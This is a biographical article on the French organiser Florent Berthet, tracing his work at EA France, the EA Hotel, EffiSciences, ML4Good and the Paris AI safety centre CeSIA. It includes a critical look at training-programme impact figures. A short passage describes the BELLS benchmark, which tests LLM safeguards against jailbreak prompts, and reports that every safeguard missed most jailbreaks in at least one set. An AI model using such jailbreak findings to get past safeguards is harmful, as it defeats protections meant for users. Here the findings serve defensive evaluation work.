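# Florent Berthet: a professional biography, from EA France to the French Center for AI Safety

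## Teaching, EA France and the EA Hotel

Florent Berthet is a French organiser who sets up and runs non-profits. He co-founded EA France, the French effective altruism association, then directed EffiSciences, a non-profit that encourages students and researchers to work on major global risks. In 2024 he co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety centre in Paris, and became its head of operations.

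Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, which describes EA as both "an intellectual project" of working out how to benefit others as much as possible and "a practical project" of acting on the answer. Some members pledge to donate a share of their income, most often a tenth. Others look for a job in which they expect to do more good than their donations would. The causes they work on include global poverty, animal welfare and AI. Berthet's early public writing consists largely of short comments on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board.

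AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. The technical research is about how to build systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. The policy work is about how to get governments and companies to build them that way, and to coordinate instead of racing each other.

Field-building means bringing people, training, institutions and money into a young field rather than doing its research. When CeSIA's founders raised money in 2024 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, they listed university courses, bootcamps, a textbook, online programmes and mentoring as field-building. A field-builder's results mostly appear in other people's careers, so they are hard to count and harder to credit to any one person.

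Berthet's earliest known work was in education. According to the *Our Team* page of CEEALAR, a British charity he has helped govern, he founded and directed an alternative school in Lyon and taught entrepreneurship to engineering students for three years. No public source appears to give his degree, the school's name or the dates of either job. His undated EA Forum profile, under the username FlorentBerthet, lists his location as Lyon and his work experience as six to fifteen years.

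### EA France

EA France's founding date is also uncertain. The association was active by 11 August 2018, when two of its members spoke at Les Estivales de la question animale, a French summer event about animals. Broi and Green (2018), in *L'altruisme efficace pour les animaux*, opened by asking how to help others as much as possible with limited resources. They described effective altruism as a way of thinking about the best means of helping and of putting them into practice, and said its adherents try to widen their circle of empathy.

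According to its *Altruisme Efficace France* profile on the French jobs site makesense, the association aims to help people and organisations that want to act in the way that most benefits the world, make it easier for them to coordinate, and encourage them to get involved. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism in French* page includes examples of its members' work, such as Louise Verkin's announcement, from around 2022, of a project to translate EA texts into French, and a retrospective on a 2025 summit in Paris. Volunteers also run local gatherings. The programme for one of these, *Meetup Aix en Provence*, was an hour each of open discussion, debate and free time, with a game for anyone who wanted to stay.

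Most of this dates from well after the association's early years, and there is no evidence that Berthet contributed to any of it. EA France also gave makesense no measurement of its own impact, so it is unknown how many people the association reached while he was involved, or what they went on to do.

Two accounts of who ran EA France seem to conflict. CEEALAR's list describes Laura Green, the co-speaker of August 2018, as a co-founder who "ran the organisation as executive director". CeSIA's 2024 appeal on Manifund describes Berthet as someone who "previously co-founded and ran EA France". Both can be true, because co-founders of a small association often run it together or one after the other, and "ran" in a one-line biography need not refer to a formal post.

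Only Green, however, is listed as executive director. CEEALAR's entry for Berthet lists him as director of the school in Lyon but only as a co-founder of EA France. His Manifund profile, *Florent Berthet*, likewise lists him as a co-founder of EA France and a former director of EffiSciences. Most likely, he helped run EA France as one of its founders while Green held the top job, at least for a time. How they divided the work and when Berthet stepped back are unknown.

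### The EA Hotel

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), better known as the EA Hotel, is a charity in Blackpool. Greg Colbourn, who had pledged part of his income to charity in 2010, founded it. It gives people free or subsidised accommodation, a place to work, and help with learning and meeting others, so that they can study or do research without having to earn their rent. The idea is that cheap rooms in a seaside town let a small amount of money support a lot of this work.

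Berthet served on CEEALAR's board with Colbourn and Sasha Cooper, a software developer long active in EA. They were the only three trustees when the charity advertised for more. According to the advertisement, trustees are ultimately responsible for whether the charity meets its objectives. They assess applications from people who want to stay, and so decide who gets the subsidy. They also hire managers and judge their performance, review budgets and broad plans, settle questions that affect the whole organisation, and consider whether the board lacks any skills. Ideally, the managers make day-to-day decisions. The trustees meet them monthly for a summary and check in with them every six weeks. The work is unpaid and remote, and takes about two hours a week, with more in an emergency.

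The board acknowledged that the charity's funding had never been secure, which limited what the staff could do, and that the trustees were short of time and relevant experience. They had had very little capacity to evaluate the hotel's impact. Their best guess was that at least 10% of the people it housed went on to do very high-value work, and that most residents thought they had done substantially better than they would have without it. They defended the 10% figure by appeal to "hits-based giving", the idea that a funder can accept many modest outcomes for the sake of a few large ones. That is a respectable way to run a fund, but it makes the case for the hotel depend almost entirely on the 10% figure, which the people running the charity estimated themselves, without a comparison group.

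The date Berthet left the board has to be inferred. The recruitment notice gives a deadline of 18 October without a year. The Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry, in the official register for England and Wales, dates Colbourn's appointment to 3 June 2020 and those of Dušan Nešić and Kyle Smith to 21 November 2023. Since the notice names neither Nešić nor Smith as a trustee, the deadline was most likely in a year from 2020 to 2023.

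In the summer of 2022, Berthet advertised on the EA Forum for a full-time operations manager in Blackpool who would welcome guests, supervise repairs, keep up the fire-safety procedures and cook vegan food about twice a week. His post slightly narrows the possible dates of the recruitment notice, which mentions three recently hired operations managers and so would fit October 2022 or October 2023 better than the earlier years.

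By March 2026 the register listed only Colbourn, Nešić and Smith. CEEALAR's list of its people has the same three as trustees and Berthet, Cooper and Laura Green among its advisers. So Berthet moved from trustee to adviser between the recruitment notice and March 2026. A handover around November 2023, when the two new trustees arrived, would fit the known facts, but no document dates his departure.

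### Comments on building a community

Berthet's brief EA Forum comments are the best evidence of how he thought about organising people in these years. Two are worth describing in detail because in each he was answering a specific complaint about the movement.

On 6 May 2018 a member writing as Joey, who had earlier started a project called Charity Science, argued in *The Importance of EA Dedication and Why it Should Be Encouraged* that EA had come to undervalue dedication. Someone who earns $100,000 and gives away 10% can double their donation by doubling their salary or by giving 20%, and Joey (2018) argued that giving 20% is far easier for most people. A person who gives half of their income donates as much as fifty people on the same income who give 1% each. He thought dedication had an even larger effect in jobs at EA organisations, because it affects whether a researcher picks the useful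 topic over the enjoyable one and whether a manager hires the best applicant or a friend. Yet he thought the movement now played down its more demanding pledges and regarded self-sacrifice with some suspicion. He wanted dedication to be encouraged openly, with allowance for people whose circumstances ruled it out.

Berthet replied the next day. He wrote that the community was trying to find a point between two slogans, one that small efforts are good and EA should stay fun, and the other that EA is a moral duty requiring full dedication. He considered this a false dichotomy. The first slogan is about psychology and the second about philosophy, so a person can accept both, and under the right conditions people can be very dedicated and enjoy themselves. He argued that dedication, like motivation, "can only be increased indirectly", so he thought it better to find out what produces dedication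 and work on that than to tell people to be more dedicated.

For a first list of causes he borrowed ikigai, a Japanese idea of a worthwhile life that popular accounts draw as four overlapping circles, and he attached a recommendation to each circle:

- What you love: reach more people who already like the work that needs doing, partly by showing the enjoyable side of such careers.
- What you are good at: headhunt people with the right skills, and train those who lack them.
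- What the world needs: identify more ways of doing good.
- What you can be paid for: fund more projects.

The proposal usefully turns an argument about character into a list of things an organiser can do, but it does not address Joey's main mechanism, social anchoring. Joey argued that if a community treats a 50% donor exactly as it treats a 10% donor, fewer people will give 50%. Praise and shared norms are also indirect influences, and Berthet did not say why an organiser should leave them out. He had no data, and in effect acknowledged this when he asked whether anyone knew of a science of dedication. Nobody seems to have answered him directly. Three days later, another commenter made the related point that whether a sense of opportunity or a sense of obligation produces more committed people is an empirical question, and that salespeople appear to have settled on opportunity.

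The other exchange concerned jobs. By 26 February 2019, a pseudonymous member who had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students had published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The post describes 20 applications to EA organisations in twelve months, which took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offer. The writer complained partly about the movement's message. As they heard it, the movement desperately needed talented people, but this changed once talented people applied. They wrote that they would have chosen their applications more carefully and looked at other careers sooner if they had known how strong the competition was.

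"We can clearly do better," Berthet answered, and offered five ideas. Recruiters should be completely open about how many people had applied for a post, so that applicants did not overestimate their chances. The community should help new organisations start by giving them publicity and early-stage funding. Existing organisations should grow so that they could hire more people, with help from experienced mentors if they needed it. People should stop talking as if employers were either "EA" or "non-EA", and should recommend far more than the usual 20 or so EA organisations as good places to work. An online platform for projects would let people contribute without being hired.

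Berthet's suggestion about applicant numbers answers the writer's complaint most directly, and it would take recruiters almost no effort. A commenter, apparently the person whom the original writer calls Denise, objected to his ideas about new and larger organisations, arguing that creating more "capital letter EA jobs" meant persisting with a failing strategy. She said the community was growing faster than its organisations, so there were unlikely to be enough jobs in the medium term, and members would do better with strong networks inside their own professions. Berthet agreed "100%" that more EA jobs would not be enough and pointed to what he had already said about the false divide between employers. He wanted both more capacity inside the movement and a changed message, in which the work done at EA-branded organisations was only "the tip of the iceberg". The original writer thought his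 points were good, subject to Denise's caveat.

This was a real concession, but he still maintained that new organisations were worth founding. Some of his other comments, which are harder to date, were similarly practical. He asked one organiser about fellowships of four weeks instead of eight, and told another member that he was "somewhat bullish" on testing a platform that would pay bounties for EA tasks.

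### An early question about AI safety

The earliest dated sign of Berthet's interest in AI safety predates all of these exchanges and the first dated trace of EA France. On 11 June 2015, Nate Soares took questions on the EA Forum, having just become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the technical problems of long-term AI safety. Berthet congratulated him on the new position and asked what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years.

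Soares (2015), in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, answered "FAI", short for friendly AI, and noted that he had been asked what he hoped for, not what he expected. In a longer answer, he said the milestone he most wanted was a theory he called "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideally intelligent agent under simplifying assumptions that do not hold in the real world. Soares wanted a version without those assumptions that would explain how to build a friendly AI by brute force with unlimited computing power. Nobody knew how to do even this. Soares wrote that even then he would not know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is about as simple a goal as one could set.

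Researchers still needed a good account of how an agent should reason about the consequences of actions it does not take, and a model of sound reasoning by an agent smaller than the world it reasons about. Soares called five years a "pretty wildly optimistic" timeline for the whole theory and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any part of it. MIRI's research team then had three members, with a fourth due in August.

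The question shows that Berthet knew of MIRI by the middle of 2015 and was curious about its plans, but it is weak evidence of anything more, since he also commented on the Forum about lab-grown meat as a remedy for climate change and about why extraterrestrials probably don't exist. A few undated items are closer to his later work. He recommended AI Safety Ideas, a collaborative research platform, to another member. In a discussion of the far future, he argued that speeding up economic growth now would add little to the value of what comes later, because that value will depend mostly on major events unrelated to today's growth rate. His example was the launch of self-replicating space probes, not AI. His FlorentBerthet page also appears to list a post he wrote, "Bottlenecks and Solutions for the X-Risk Ecosystem". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable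 catastrophe.

Berthet does not seem to have published an account of why he moved from general EA organising to AI safety.

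## Directing EffiSciences and training AI safety students

Siméon Campos and Jérémy Andréoletti were among the founders of EffiSciences, which began in January 2022 and came to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, called it "a university student group" when recommending a grant of $9,600 for its student programmes. By June 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and four employees.

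Berthet became director of EffiSciences, but no known source names him as a founder. He was involved by 30 June 2023, when he co-signed a long report on its AI safety work. The earliest evidence of his title is an undated fundraising appeal on Manifund, in which EffiSciences listed him as director. EffiSciences linked to the June report as recent and expected its money to run out at the end of April 2024, so the appeal was probably written between those dates. He was still executive director when CeSIA, which EffiSciences created in May 2024, made its own fundraising appeal. The dates he took and left the post are unknown.

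Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (spelled Ségerie in some sources) headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024 and did much of the teaching. According to his CV, he studied engineering at the École des Ponts and then took the MVA, a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. He worked on machine learning for brain imaging as a research intern, and was chief technology officer of a start-up that built a search engine for literature reviews. He also assisted at two technical AI safety bootcamps, MLAB in Berkeley and ARENA in London. Diane Letourneur headed the biological risks unit and taught a seminar on the subject at ENS in Paris.

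Berthet's own contribution is less clear, since no public source credits him with designing or teaching a particular programme. But his Manifund profile lists the EffiSciences appeal as his project, so he raised money for the organisation. He also helped write the account of its first year.

### The first year of programmes

That account comes from *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023). Léo Dana is the first-named author, and Campos and Andréoletti were among five colleagues who helped. The three authors wrote for other field-builders and were frank about which activities had disappointed them.

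They reported reaching 700 students, 30 of whom were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. The amount of contact varied widely. Around 400 of the students had attended a talk or one of EffiSciences' own hackathons, while only 36 had taken ML4Good, the residential course they considered their best programme.

| Programme | Scale | What the organisers counted afterwards |
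|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 courses, 36 participants | 16 "highly involved" |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 looking to learn more, 2 due to teach it |
| Training days | 3 days, 45 students | No figure |
| EffiSciences hackathons | 2 events, 150 students | 3 highly involved |
| Hosted Apart Research hackathons | 4 events | 3 prizes |
| Talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
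| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | "Did not work well" |

For ML4Good, two teachers took 16 to 20 trainees to a house in the countryside for ten days. At the start, the trainees spent about seven hours a day on technical work. They began with the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and worked up to writing a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, from scratch. They also learned the basics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. In the evenings they heard talks and went through a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. They spent the last days on reading and small projects. Dana and colleagues took much of the technical material from MLAB, but their version was shorter and much cheaper, at about €900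 per participant.

The Turing Seminar was a for-credit university course taught on the MVA and at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. It had ten two-hour sessions and about 1,000 slides, which Segerie made. It covered what AI systems could do, then how they might cause harm, and finally interpretability. Segerie describes it as the first accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the EU. The course was not a very efficient way to draw people into the field. The organizers gave one reason, which was that many of the best students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. They kept the course because it earned them credibility with the universities and showed that topics such as interpretability were mature enough to teach. They also condensed it into a single training day, which cost €100 in food, and found this a cheap way to identify candidates for ML4Good.

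The first hackathon, in October 2022, was about robustness under distribution shift, meaning how well a system copes with data unlike the data it learned from. A second ran remotely for two months with the Collège de France. The report says the two hackathons took too much time and money, about €12,000, and that it would have been better for students to discuss the risks than to spend the time on PyTorch. By its figures, the hackathons cost about €4,000 for each person who became highly involved, against about €2,000 for ML4Good. This supports the report's view, but the difference is smaller than the percentages of participants who became highly involved suggest (2% for the hackathons against 44% for ML4Good), and the ML4Good participants were keener to begin with.

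Hosting hackathons for Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, worked better, because EffiSciences only had to book a room and the students already knew the subject. The students won three prizes, but none of their proposals had led to a finished publication by June 2023. Talks for students mostly failed to keep them engaged, and the authors concluded that one-to-one contact was necessary. Guests included Nate Soares, whom Berthet had questioned online in 2015 about MIRI's plans.

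The clearest failure was the Lovelace programme, which put 20 students into four self-study groups in November 2022. The organisers hoped that members would keep each other accountable and so need less mentoring. The remote groups had trouble arranging meetings and soon stopped. Some members ran out of time or motivation, and the groups did not ask for the help available. Dana and colleagues recommended that anyone trying the idea again provide a weekly reading list and mentoring at least every three weeks. They had more success with a Friday gathering at ENS Ulm, which had a talk and discussion followed by an afternoon of working side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months.

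### What the ML4Good figures are worth

To compare such different activities, Dana and colleagues estimated how much extra AI safety work people would do in the coming months because of EffiSciences, measured in full-time workers. They called this measure the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". Two people who each worked half-time because of a course would count as one.

They credited the two ML4Good courses with 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per course. At €900 per participant, the courses cost €32,400 for 36 people, or roughly €4,400 per full-time equivalent. Across all its activities, the unit counted 43 highly engaged people and 23 full-time equivalents.

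There are several reasons to doubt that adding a new full-time worker to AI safety cost only €4,400, which would be extraordinarily cheap.

The estimate covers only the next few months. Some of the 43 "highly engaged" people had internships or did policy work, but studying, writing blog posts and helping to run courses also counted. The table has a line for the founding of the AI safety unit, so the total of 23 includes some of the unit's own founders and volunteers.

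The cost estimate is probably too low as well. By 2025 an ML4Good course cost about €30,000 for some 20 people, or €1,500 each, and the largest expense was pay for teachers, assistants and a cook. If the early courses relied on volunteers or on staff paid from another budget, the €900 leaves out much of their cost. At €1,500 per person and the same success rate, a full-time equivalent would cost about €7,300. That would still be cheap, so the exact cost matters less than whether the 7.4 is right.

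The evidence is weakest on whether that number is "counterfactual", because the organisers themselves judged what people would have done otherwise, soon after the events and without a comparison group. Someone who gives up ten days to study AI safety is already interested in it, and some of the 16 would surely have entered the field another way. A natural test would be to follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how many entered the field anyway.

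Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a later count of what the original 36 went on to do. In its 2024 appeal, CeSIA gave totals of more than 1,000 students reached and "more than 30 people" directed towards AI safety careers, compared with 700 and 30 the year before. CeSIA may have just cautiously repeated the old careers figure, but the new one is no evidence that the early results had multiplied.

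Later figures for ML4Good mostly measure satisfaction. When raising money for another course, EffiSciences reported that participants' average rating of their own understanding had risen from 2.76 to 3.47, on an unstated scale, and that they rated the course 9 out of 10. Segerie reports that 98% would recommend it. He also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, but gives no count or method. These figures are good evidence that people liked the course, but very weak evidence of its effects.

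BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, did a better follow-up than EffiSciences because it counted jobs some time after its course instead of estimating future work. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* analysed 342 people who had taken the online course. From their applications, BlueDot estimated that 18 (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted. It then searched their online profiles and sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (37%) now worked on it roughly full-time. This follow-up also lacked a comparison group, and interest in AI safety grew quickly over the same period, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the course.

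A later EffiSciences course also shows how unreliable this kind of self-assessment can be. In March 2025 the organisation ran a five-day biosecurity course for 14 people, modelled on ML4Good. Its final report on Manifund gave a cost of €200 to €250 per new career path. Claybrough, an ML4Good teacher and former EffiSciences board member, then posted corrections, because the first version had gone up before a collaborator could comment. The corrections lowered the number of participants who had finished a project from 11 to 9 and the number who had already changed direction from three to two, and raised the cost per new career path to between €200 and €400. Even that looks too low, because the course cost €6,000 and the corrected estimate of five to ten new career paths implies €600 to €1,200 each. Berthet has no known connection with this course, but EffiSciences was using a similar kind of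 estimate to the one it used in 2023.

No one seems to have published a challenge to the June 2023 numbers. Dana and colleagues called them estimates and thought they would be higher if they included the courses that other groups had started with their help.

### Few people, and getting them started

The authors' main advice to other field-builders was to "optimize for a very small number of people". Internships and PhD places in AI safety were scarce, so only extremely capable and motivated people were likely to get one. The authors thought organisers could often recognise these people in advance. This is sensible advice for spending a small budget, but it makes the counterfactual problem worse, because people who are recognisably exceptional in their drive before the course are more likely to have managed without it.

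Places in research programmes are also scarce. If a programme has a fixed number of openings, a French trainee who gets one takes it from another applicant, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. The authors described the existing routes into research as "clogged" and wanted to create openings of their own. EffiSciences already had one research intern, planned to take more, and was looking into a research lab in Paris. In 2019, Berthet had suggested much the same remedy for the shortage of EA jobs.

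Dana and colleagues also argued that getting people started matters at least as much as teaching them. In their experience, much of a bootcamp's value came from showing attendees that they could be doing meaningful work within two years, which is why they made ML4Good so short. A participant in the 2024 German course made a similar point in *Reflections on ML4Good*, writing that ten days would not make anyone "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety, but might get them started.

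Most members of the Lovelace groups had already been through ML4Good, and several still gave up when left to themselves, which is evidence that a short course is not enough. Study groups and hackathons were meant to continue the teaching after such a course, so the groups' failure removed part of the plan. The weekly meetings at ENS Ulm suggest that people kept going when they had a place to meet and others to work with, which is harder to provide for trainees who live in other cities or countries.

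### ML4Good after EffiSciences

ML4Good spread abroad almost immediately. Alumni of the first course formed a group in Lausanne and ran a course in Switzerland in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organise a course in Germany. By early 2025, ML4Good had also run courses in the UK and Brazil and was recruiting for one in Colombia.

ML4Good then became a separate organisation under Gardner. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 directly to the organisation in January 2025, following earlier support in May 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. The repeated and growing grants suggest that an outside funder was satisfied, although neither grant notice explains the decision.

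Carolina Oliveira and Gardner were its two full-time employees in 2025, when Oliveira described to Gaspar how it worked. It was running 12 courses that year. A typical round drew 130 to 150 applications, and the staff interviewed about 40 applicants and chose 20. They had added the interviews because applicants could now use language models to fake motivation on a written form. They had also begun to look beyond students to people with work experience, partly because the board expected advanced AI sooner and wanted recruits who could contribute straight away.

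In 2026 the courses lasted eight days and came in two versions, one technical and one on governance and strategy. ML4Good advertised six for the spring, in Europe, South Africa and Canada, and ML4Good (2026) announced four more in France and the UK for September and October. At about 20 people each, the ten courses had room for about 200 participants, more than five times as many as the two courses Berthet and his co-authors had written about. A mid-career project manager with no background in machine learning took a governance course in Lyon that May and wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*.

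## Co-founding CeSIA and running its operations

CeSIA started in 2024 as a project of EffiSciences, while Berthet was executive director there. Its founders have given two starting dates. In their Manifund appeal, they wrote that EffiSciences had established the centre in May 2024, but when they announced CeSIA to other AI safety organisers late that year, they wrote that they had created it in March. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a CeSIA funding proposal from December 2025, says that CeSIA had not existed "just over a year and a half ago", which fits May a little better. The founders may have begun work in March and launched CeSIA in May, but they have not explained the difference.

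CeSIA was not at first a separate legal entity. Berthet told a would-be donor to give to EffiSciences, which he called CeSIA's "current legal structure until we register it as a separate non-profit". By late 2024 CeSIA had a five-member board, and *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a later CeSIA newsletter, describes it as a Paris non-profit. Neither fact shows when it registered, because a project inside another association can have a board and fairly call itself non-profit. No public source seems to give a registration date.

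Four board members came from other AI safety and governance groups, and one came from LightOn, a French AI company. One of the five, Jonathan Claybrough, also coordinated a CeSIA project, so the board was not entirely separate from the staff it oversaw.

### The founders and Berthet's job

CeSIA had four co-founders. Segerie became executive director, Berthet head of operations, Manuel Bimich head of strategy and Alexandre Variengien head of research. Bimich had worked with EffiSciences' AI division since its early days. Variengien was an independent researcher who had interned at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in California, and written his master's thesis at Conjecture, a London AI company. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, joined as part-time scientific director.

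Variengien's time on the staff may have been short. In its late-2024 announcement, CeSIA called him a co-founder but listed him among its outside collaborators, not its team. *Alexandre Variengien*, an undated profile from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still lists him as head of research. Of the four, only Segerie and Berthet appear in the December 2025 team list, though that list was for a single project and may have left people out.

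By late 2024 Berthet's title had become chief operating officer. CeSIA does not seem to have published a description of the post, so his duties have to be inferred from limited evidence. On Manifund, he answered questions about the organisation's strategy and dealt with donations. He promised to allocate a donor's gift to CeSIA if the donor included their name, and offered to confirm the amount and date by email.

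Berthet also works on hiring. In May 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a jobs site, listed him as the contact for questions about a CeSIA operations post covering administration, finance, human resources, recruitment, calendars and travel. He probably oversees much of that work, although the notice describes only the new recruit's duties. Applicants for a communications post on the same site could also write to him, but CeSIA's own hiring announcement gave the address of a colleague, Felix, so Berthet was not handling recruitment alone.

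### The 2024 funding appeal

The founders' Manifund budget was $338,000 for twelve months. Of this, $212,000 was for salaries for five full-time and two part-time staff, or six full-time equivalents. Another $74,000 was for programmes, with $50,000 for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops. The other $52,000 was for general expenses such as offices, equipment, transport and computing.

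They had already raised $150,000 and needed another $188,000. They said the $150,000 would cover the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's post. It would not cover Berthet's post, so he was partly raising his own salary. At the budget's average of about $35,000 per full-time post, two and a half posts would cost only about $88,000, so either these posts paid well above the average or some of the $150,000 went to other things.

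The appeal almost certainly failed on Manifund. Nathan Metzger, the would-be donor, complained that it had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little visibility, and said he had been unable to give through it. Berthet sent him to EffiSciences' donation page instead.

CeSIA found money elsewhere. In its announcement, it thanked Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation, but did not give amounts. By then it had eight employees and three freelancers, more than the seven people in the budget, so the failed appeal evidently did not hold it back much.

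The founders had also set out how the project might go wrong. They worried that companies and policymakers would resist it, and that it would be hard to find people who both understood the subject and had contacts in policy circles. They also saw a risk of further dividing AI ethics and AI safety researchers in France, who were already somewhat split. Their remedy was to invite people from both sides to the same round tables.

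### Nanda's question about focus

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on the appeal's page why such a small and new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and field-building at once, and how worried the founders were about spreading themselves too thin.

Berthet agreed that this was a fair point. He wrote that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its missions, but for now it seemed worth trying several approaches to learn which had the most impact and which the team could drop. He thought all three mattered if CeSIA wanted to "nudge France towards more safety". He also thought they supported one another, and that with more than 15 dedicated volunteers, the team could pursue them together.

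He was surest about field-building because EffiSciences had done it for two years, the team knew how much time it took, and the work brought in volunteers. The research needed only a few technical people, all working on one project, the safeguard benchmark BELLS. If money or staff ran short, they would work on only a few benchmarks. The research also helped with policy, because public institutions were interested in CeSIA's tools and expertise.

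Advocacy was the least developed of the three. CeSIA had talked to a few public institutions about technical collaboration but had not begun policy advocacy, and was still recruiting someone to do it. One employee, at about half time, and three or four volunteers worked on public awareness by collaborating with journalists, writing a newsletter and posting on social media.

Berthet acknowledged in his answer that this work was at an early stage. He expected to know more within weeks about which outreach methods worked, but he did not say what result would lead CeSIA to drop one. He was also a little optimistic in counting volunteers as spare capacity, since someone has to organise them.

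By late 2024, CeSIA had not cut back. It now described four areas of work, having split advocacy into governance and public outreach, and its founders repeated that they might narrow their focus later. Their one big change was to spin off ML4Good so that it could expand. This relieved CeSIA of a large commitment, but ML4Good was part of the work Berthet had been most confident about, so the spin-off was a response to growth rather than failure.

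By 2026, CeSIA had shifted further toward advocacy. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) describes a team with three policy tracks: French AI governance and the G7, the EU's AI rules, and international red lines. The three posts CeSIA advertised that May were in policy analysis, communications and operations, with none in research or teaching. Advocacy had barely begun when Nanda asked his question, but it became CeSIA's main work within two years.

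Research and teaching continued on a smaller scale. Segerie still teaches the Turing Seminar, and from 2026 to 2028 he is working on risk modelling for the EU AI Office, in a consortium that evaluates the risk of AI systems manipulating people. CeSIA also continued its public outreach. In 2025, it sought funding for one full-time person to advise YouTubers for three to six months, in a proposal titled *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*.

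The claim that the activities support one another has held up fairly well. Diego Dorn, the main contributor to BELLS, had been head teacher on some ML4Good courses, and Claybrough, another ML4Good teacher, coordinated CeSIA's project on AI risks and their solutions. The OECD included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and also worked with CeSIA on risk thresholds, though there is no evidence that the listing led to that work.

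It is harder to tell whether CeSIA learned which activities had the most impact. In 2024 its founders promised articles on how they evaluated their projects quantitatively. Segerie's 2026 publication list has no such article.

### BELLS, the Atlas and the EU code

BELLS (Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards) tests the systems that companies often put around large language models to catch misuse, rather than the models themselves. Dorn, Variengien, Segerie and Corruble presented it in 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set.

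This worst-case result does not measure a safeguard's average performance, but it is useful because an attacker can keep trying different kinds of prompt until one gets through. CeSIA concluded that existing safeguards often fail in situations their training did not cover. Hadrien Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn published another paper on misuse detection in 2025.

The *AI Safety Atlas* is a textbook that began as an adaptation of the Turing Seminar. Its first-named authors are Markov Grey and Segerie, and most of its funding came from Ryan Kidd, who makes grants through Manifund. CeSIA claimed in December 2025 that "thousands of students" used it, while Segerie says more than 1,000. Neither explains how they counted, so the lower figure is safer to repeat.

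The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting, and according to Segerie, the final draft includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word. He does not identify them in his CV, so their importance is hard to judge.

CeSIA did not get everything it wanted. The code requires companies to define how much systemic risk they will accept. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), CeSIA complained that developers still assessed themselves against thresholds they had set.

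CeSIA's largest audience came from YouTube. It advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month. The founders concluded that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, which assumes that every view came from a different French person.

No source describes a specific role for Berthet in any of this work. He is not an author of either safeguard paper, and CeSIA names other people as leads on the textbook and the policy work. In a team of eight, he probably did most of the hiring, paying and organising of the people who did the work, but there is no way to measure how much difference he made.

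### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's most prominent project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. CeSIA's proposed examples include autonomous cyberweapons, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that get around human control. CeSIA launched the call in September 2025 with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Segerie initiated the call and was one of its leaders.

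More than 200 people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, presented it at the UN General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, described it to the Security Council. That is a lot of attention for a group of CeSIA's size, but the signatures don't bind any government.

In December 2025, CeSIA proposed a plan to get such commitments, seeking at least $150,000 with a goal of $400,000. Berthet, Charles Martinet and Arthur Grimonpont were to support the plan with analysis and operations. Half of it concerned AI companies, whose thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ. For AI that speeds up AI research, for example, CeSIA put OpenAI's threshold at a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's at twofold. It argued that such differences put the more cautious companies at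 a disadvantage, which common thresholds would remove.

The other half was diplomatic. CeSIA wanted to find a state to champion the idea, then obtain a G7 statement in June 2026, while France held the presidency, and a UN General Assembly resolution in September. The G7 statement would commit governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown of AI development if a serious warning came.

Some of the preparatory work went ahead. In February 2026 CeSIA held a workshop in Delhi with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. In March it held an event in London with FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to compare thresholds with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs.

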